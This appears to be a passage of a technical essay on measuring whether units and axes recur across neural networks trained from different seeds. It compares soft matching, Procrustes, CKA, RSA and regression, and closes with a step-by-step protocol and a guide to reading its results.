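Weak activations could also hide a match. Suppose two neurons both activate at 10 on the same 1% of tokens, and each also has unrelated background activity with a variance of 1. Their correlation over all tokens is 0.50, but it rises to 0.99 if the background is zero outside those tokens. Repeating Gurnee and colleagues' test with weak activations set to zero would show whether this explains why so few neurons counted as universal. Weak activations would also have to be set to zero in the baseline's random mixtures, since this could improve their match too.

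If units match poorly because superposition packs features differently in each seed, they should match poorly even when the features match well. Wider layers should then improve the match between units, as long as the number of features grows more slowly than the width, because more features could have their own units. A better architecture of the same width should help only if it leaves the network with fewer features to pack. If Cammarata is right, fixing the architecture should make the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer much easier to interpret at any width. It should also improve the match across seeds if training tends to divide concepts the same way each time.

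Researchers could test this by training the original and improved versions of InceptionV1 from several seeds each, at several widths, and measuring the basis privilege of the last layer. A large increase from the architecture alone would favor Cammarata's account. A small increase would be harder to interpret, because clean neurons that divide concepts differently would also match poorly.

A more direct test would check whether the same concepts share a neuron in every seed. Under superposition, as Cammarata describes it, a network can combine features in many almost equally good ways, so the combinations should vary from seed to seed. Suppose 100 concepts share 50 neurons, two to a neuron. If each network pairs them at random, a concept has a 1 in 99 chance of keeping its partner in a second network. If networks instead pair related concepts, most pairs should recur.

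The test also needs to control for how often concepts occur together. Longon and colleagues note that networks may combine features that rarely occur together, and two networks trained on the same images learn from the same co-occurrences. Cats and cars could therefore share a neuron in every seed even under superposition. Researchers could compare related pairs of concepts with unrelated pairs that occur together just as rarely. Cammarata's account predicts that the related pairs will share neurons far more often, and in the same combinations across seeds.

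## Choosing a comparison for networks trained from different seeds

Anyone who compares two training runs has to decide which differences between them to ignore. The order of the units almost never matters, but a rotation might, depending on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to reuse a description of one unit in a second network needs that unit to have a counterpart there. Moving a linear classifier from one network to the other requires only a linear map between the two layers.

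### What each measure ignores

Let X and Y again hold two layers' responses to the same inputs. Several measures fit a map to bring X as close as possible to Y, and they differ in the maps they allow. One-to-one matching allows only a reordering of the units, as when weights are aligned before averaging. *Procrustes analysis* allows any rotation or reflection, usually after centering both layers and scaling them to the same overall size. Linear regression allows any weights. Every reordering is also a rotation or reflection, and each of those is also a linear map, so a more permissive measure always fits at least as closely on the inputs used for fitting. But *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) allows only rotations and reflections because a general linear map can absorb differences in scale and reshape the covariance.

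Two popular summary measures need no map. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y are centered and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs in each layer, then correlates the two lists.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
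| One-to-one matching | Order of the units | Does each unit have its own counterpart? |
| Soft matching | Order, and copying every unit equally often | Do layers of different widths contain similar tuning curves in similar proportions? |
| Procrustes | Rotation, reflection, shift, overall scale | Do the activation patterns form the same shape? |
| Linear CKA | The same as Procrustes | Do the strongest components arrange the inputs alike? |
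| RSA | Rotation and reflection, if it uses ordinary distances | Are the same pairs of inputs close together in both layers? |
| Linear regression | Any invertible affine map of the source | Can weighted sums of one layer's units reproduce the other layer? |

RSA often uses one minus the correlation between two activation patterns instead of the distance between them. Computing the correlation subtracts each pattern's average over units, which removes the pattern's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation can change that component, so it can change the result slightly.

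The measures also can't be ranked from strictest to loosest. Suppose one network has the units u1 and u2 from the earlier example, and another has u1 and 3u2. Matching by correlation gives a perfect score of 1 because correlation ignores each unit's scale. CKA gives only 0.78 because tripling one unit stretches the square of activation patterns into a rectangle.

### Soft matching as a transport problem

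One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams removed this restriction by treating the matching as a transport problem.

For two layers of width N, the one-to-one distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YP‖ over all permutation matrices P. A permutation only moves columns, so the squared distance is the sum of the squared distances between paired tuning curves:

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖².

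Here Pᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan pairs xᵢ with yⱼ and 0 otherwise. We can think of each xᵢ as a warehouse holding one load of goods, each yⱼ as a customer who needs one load, and the squared distance between them as the cost of shipping a load. If there are as many warehouses as customers, allowing warehouses to split their loads never lowers the minimum total cost. This is because the total cost is linear in the share of each load sent to each customer, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the set of allowed plans. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, those corners are exactly the permutations, in which each warehouse sends its whole load to a different customer.

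With Nx warehouses and Ny customers, each warehouse instead sends out 1/Nx of the goods and each customer receives 1/Ny. The *soft matching distance* is the square root of the lowest possible cost:

d(X, Y) = √( min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² ).

When both networks have the same width N, the best plan is a permutation divided by N, so the resulting distance is the one-to-one distance divided by √N. It is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so going from X to Y through a third network is never shorter than going directly.

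If all tuning curves have mean zero and length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2r, where r is their correlation. The plan with the smallest average squared distance, d², is therefore also the plan with the highest average correlation, s, and d² = 2 − 2s.

Suppose a two-unit network has units u1 and u2, and a three-unit network has u1, u2 and w1, a mixture of the two that correlates at 0.71 with each. Each unit in the small network sends out half of the total weight, and each unit in the large one receives a third. The best way to distribute the weight is as follows.

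| From / to | u1 | u2 | w1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| u2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The average correlation is 1/3 + 1/3 + (1/6 + 1/6) × 0.71, or 0.90, which corresponds to a distance of 0.44. The next table shows how the score changes with the third unit and gives the scores when every target unit is paired with its best partner.

| Third unit | Soft matching | Best partners, small network as target | Best partners, large network as target |
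|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture w1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| A second copy of u1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| A unit unrelated to u1 and u2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |

When the small network is the target, the best-partner score is 1 regardless of the third unit's tuning. Soft matching takes the third unit into account, but its score also falls when that unit is just a duplicate. In the second row, a sixth of the total weight has to be matched between u2 and a copy of u1, although both networks contain the same two tuning curves. Since Li and colleagues found different numbers of near-duplicate units in retrained AlexNets, a soft matching score below 1 may partly reflect a difference in the number of copies.

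Soft matching also has to match units that carry no signal. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, simulated a reference population of 100 units and two candidates. The first candidate contained all 100 signals plus 60 units of pure noise, and the second had 100 units, of which 80 matched the reference. Ordinary soft matching rated the second candidate more similar to the reference, by 0.415 to 0.339. Their partial version, which matches only a chosen fraction of the total unit weight and leaves out the worst-matched units, rated the first more similar, by 0.715 to 0.645.

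Leaving units out raises the score, so the rotated baseline must also be allowed to leave units out. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla recomputed the partial match after rotating one of two ResNet18s, and the score fell at every fraction and depth they tested, even among the best-matched units. But partial matching doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, and the researcher has to choose the fraction. Kapoor and colleagues look for a bend in the curve of cost against fraction, which doesn't work when the curve is smooth.

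### Permutations, rotations and linear maps compared

Kapoor and colleagues compared permutations, rotations and linear maps by the correlation between one network's units and the mapped units of the other on held-out inputs. In image classifiers trained from different seeds, linear maps scored highest and permutations lowest, as expected, but linear maps scored only slightly higher than rotations. The researchers conclude that most of the variation between seeds is rotation, with little stretching or shearing.

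That conclusion depends on having enough images. For a layer of 512 units, a rotation has 130,816 free parameters and a linear map has 262,144. The linear map is therefore more likely to overfit, which would lower its held-out score and make the gap between the two scores look smaller than it is.

All three scores fell with depth. Training raised the average Procrustes score above that of untrained networks by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half. When Kapoor and colleagues switched to 17 altered image sets, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy pictures, the early layers stayed about as well aligned as before, but the later ones diverged. A poor match deep in a network may therefore occur only with images unlike those it was trained on.

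Native axes also scored higher than rotated ones in most of the further tests. In ResNet50s trained without labels, a random rotation lowered the permutation score by 15% on average. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, native axes usually scored higher, but in at least one ResNet50 layer they scored about 3% lower.

In human brains, by contrast, rotating the axes improved the match only slightly. Among four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs, soft matching of voxels scored nearly as high as Procrustes. Linear maps did clearly better than rotations. The voxels seem to share axes but differ in how strongly they express them, although imprecise boundaries between brain regions could also contribute.

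Kapoor and colleagues interpret their networks' early convergence as evidence that shared inputs and architecture matter more than the final solution to the task. But an epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million labelled images, enough for a network to learn a good deal about the task, and they didn't measure when within that epoch the networks converged. They also tracked only the Procrustes score, which can't show when the axes began to match.

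In the language model Pythia-160M, the Procrustes score peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens of training and then levelled off or fell slightly, while the model's predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens. But De Varda and colleagues found that a rotation-invariant measure rose throughout training in their two larger Pythia models. Measures that ignore the same rotations can still disagree because they weight strong and weak components differently. The two studies also used different sentences.

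### When sensitivity to axes separates systems

A measure that ignores too many differences may give every pair of systems a similar score. Khosla and Williams compared four image-classification networks with three streams of the human visual system. With linear regression, all the combinations of network and stream scored about the same. With soft matching, convolutional networks scored higher than transformers as models of the ventral stream, and every network matched the ventral stream better than the other two.

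*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* reached a similar result by another method. The researchers split each stream's responses into 20 components, requiring the components' responses and voxel weights to be non-negative. This makes the result depend on the axes, because a rotation usually creates negative values. The result also varies from run to run, so they repeated the procedure 50 times and recorded how often each pair of images had the same strongest component. They did the same for networks, then correlated the two sets of frequencies. The scores for a trained AlexNet were as follows.

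| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse components | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Of the two standard measures, regression ranked the dorsal stream first, which is surprising for a network trained to recognize objects, while RSA ranked the ventral stream first by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. The axis-sensitive measure, based on sparse components, increased the ventral stream's lead to a factor of between 3 and 4.

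The strong ventral result doesn't show that the components themselves match well, because it depends only on which images share a strongest component. When the researchers paired the components one to one and correlated their responses, the similarity was modest in all three streams.

A measure can tell systems apart without being sensitive to axes. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether measures could recover the families of 35 vision models, where a family shares an architecture and a training method. Each measure's score was the gap between average similarity within families and between families, divided by the typical spread. RSA and CKA, which compare only geometry, scored 3.95 and 3.91, while soft matching, which is sensitive to axes, scored 3.59. Linear regression separated the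 families less well. However, a measure that separates families well may not be suited to finding matched units.

### The case for looser measures

Supporters of looser measures argue that if a linear readout can recover a distinction from both networks, then both have learned it, whether or not either has a unit for it. Neuroscientists who study population codes make a similar argument.

Chen and Bonner took this approach with more than 200,000 dimensions of vision networks. The dimensions were principal components, which are uncorrelated by construction, so that redundant units wouldn't count several times. They used ridge regression to predict each component's responses from all the sampled layers of another network, and called the median accuracy across the other networks the component's *universality*. A component could therefore count as shared even if it was spread over hundreds of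 units in several layers of the other network.

Among 20 ResNet18s that differed only in their seeds, most components had universality scores near zero, but a small group scored close to 1. The same pattern appeared across 19 networks of different architectures and across nine ResNet50s trained on different tasks. Human brain activity predicted the widely shared components best. High-variance components tend to be both shared and easy to predict. Controlling for this reduced the rank correlation between universality and similarity to the brain from 0.61 to 0.29 in the networks with different seeds.

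A search for matched units could easily have missed these shared dimensions. But the study never compared individual units, so it doesn't show that they fail to match. Chen and Bonner saw the same trend when they replaced the regression with a one-to-one mapping. Untrained networks also had shared dimensions, so a high universality score alone is not evidence of learning. These dimensions resembled brain activity much less than those in trained networks did.

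The looser measure is right for someone who wants to transfer a linear probe or know whether two networks distinguish the same things. But it can't show which units correspond, or which ones would have to change to alter a behavior.

### Comparing a match with the variation between individuals

No fixed score marks a good match, because even two members of the same species or two runs of the same network differ. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose using that variation as the standard. A researcher chooses a measure and computes the distances between all pairs of animals and from the model to each animal. The model passes if the two sets of distances are statistically indistinguishable and the model's distances are not systematically larger. The model must also behave like the animals.

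By this standard, some models are closer to the goal than they seem. Feather and colleagues estimate that the best models reach about 90% of the agreement between animals in recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex. The gap is still wide in other areas, such as the dorsomedial frontal cortex.

A model can match individual brains better than the brains match each other. Suppose half the variance in every brain's responses is shared by all brains and half is specific to the individual. Two brains then correlate at 0.5, but a model that reproduces only the shared part correlates with each of them at 0.71. Feather and colleagues mention this possibility and compare it to the wisdom of the crowd.

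The test is easy to pass with few animals. Three animals give three distances between animals and three from the model to an animal. Even if all the model's distances are larger than those between animals, a two-sided rank-sum test gives p = 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the requirement that the model's distances not be systematically larger can then reject the model. Feather and colleagues accept that poor data can make the test too lenient, and recommend checking how agreement between animals changes with the number of neurons and stimuli.

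Artificial networks suit this approach better because a researcher can train more of them. Five runs each of two designs give 20 pairs within a design and 25 between designs. If the distances between designs are no larger than those within a design, the change of design had no detectable effect on that measure. Pairs that share a run are not independent, so the significance test should shuffle the design labels of whole runs. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008.

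### A protocol for two seeds

Suppose a researcher has trained two ResNet18s from different seeds and wants to know whether a layer with 512 channels contains axes that recur across the two networks. The researcher takes 10,000 images that neither network saw in training and uses 6,000 for matching, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for the final score.

1. **Inputs.** Keep related inputs, such as frames from one video, in the same part of the split. Include many images from each category and repeat the analysis within categories. *Dogs aren't Cars* warns that when test images span many categories, agreement about the categories dominates CKA and hides disagreement about individual images. Strong category differences can dominate tuning curves in the same way.
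2. **Held-out matching.** Compute the matching score with each network in turn as the source, and average the two results. Compute soft matching as well, and decide in advance whether negative correlations count.
3. **Rotated baseline.** Average the score over at least ten random rotations of the source. With 512 uncorrelated units and identical networks, this baseline would be about 0.14. A much higher value is a sign of strong shared components.
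4. **Untrained baseline.** Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the two networks as they were before training. Compare the basis privilege before and after training, not just the raw scores.
5. **Ceiling.** Search for the optimal rotation from two starting points, the native basis and the Procrustes rotation, and use the validation images to choose between the results. The Procrustes rotation is quick to compute: if XᵀY = USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, then UVᵀ is the rotation or reflection that brings X closest to Y. Also fit a ridge regression, to estimate how well any linear map can do.
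6. **More seeds.** Repeat everything with new training runs. Ten rotations of one pair measure the noise in the baseline, but not how much the result varies between runs.

Differences in layer width can make scores misleading. Two networks with the same architecture have equally wide layers, but a study that compares several widths has to recompute the rotated baseline at each one and confirm the result with soft matching. Wide layers may also contain many nearly silent units, and correlation gives their tiny fluctuations as much weight as any other unit's activity. A partial match can leave these units out, as long as the rotated source is matched the same way.

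A single outlier can make two unrelated units appear to match. Suppose the responses of two unrelated units to 1,000 images have a variance of 1, except that both units respond to one image with a value of 100. Their correlation is 0.91, but their rank correlation, which uses only the order of the responses, is close to zero. Kapoor and colleagues found nearly identical results with rank correlations, but they used them only to score maps already fitted to the original responses, so outliers could still have influenced the maps. A stronger check also uses ranks for the matching and recomputes them after each rotation. The researcher should also rescale all units to equal variance before rotating, and repeat the analysis without the most extreme units and images.

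To check whether there are enough images, the researcher can first shuffle their order in one network. The held-out score should then be close to zero, and a higher score points to an error in the procedure. The next step is to repeat the matching with 3,000 images instead of 6,000. If the score drops noticeably, even 6,000 may be too few. Estimating the ceiling usually takes more images than matching, because it involves estimating an entire rotation instead of picking one partner per unit.

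### Reading the results

The scores in this table are invented, but each row is a pattern that could occur.

| Native | Rotated | Optimal rotation | Linear map | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.77 | Most axes recur |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.77 | Same geometry, unrelated axes |
| 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Weak recurrence, or a few strongly recurring axes |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | Shared components hide any difference between axes |
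| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 | Same information, different geometry |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | Little in common, or too few inputs |

The interpretation of the second row depends on where the responses come from. The pattern is unsurprising in a residual stream. In a layer with a nonlinearity on each unit, it would be harder to explain if the next layer also agreed up to a linear map, because Yamins and Nayebi proved that such agreement can force units to match. In that case, a researcher would first check for redundant units or an imperfect linear fit.

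The third and fourth rows need more analysis before any conclusion about the axes. Plotting each unit's advantage over the baseline would show whether a small average comes from a few units or from all of them. Removing the strongest shared components from both networks, using only the matching images to find them, should lower the rotated score. If the native score stays well above the rotated score, those components had been hiding recurring axes.

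The result in the fifth row can occur when two networks represent the same features at very different strengths or pack them at different angles. Comparing the latents of several sparse autoencoders per network may help in these cases.

The untrained baseline matters most for the first row. If the gap between native and rotated scores is just as large in the untrained pair, the architecture and the inputs are enough to produce it. If the gap appears only after training, learning produced it, but separating the effects of the task, the data and the optimizer would require changing them one at a time.
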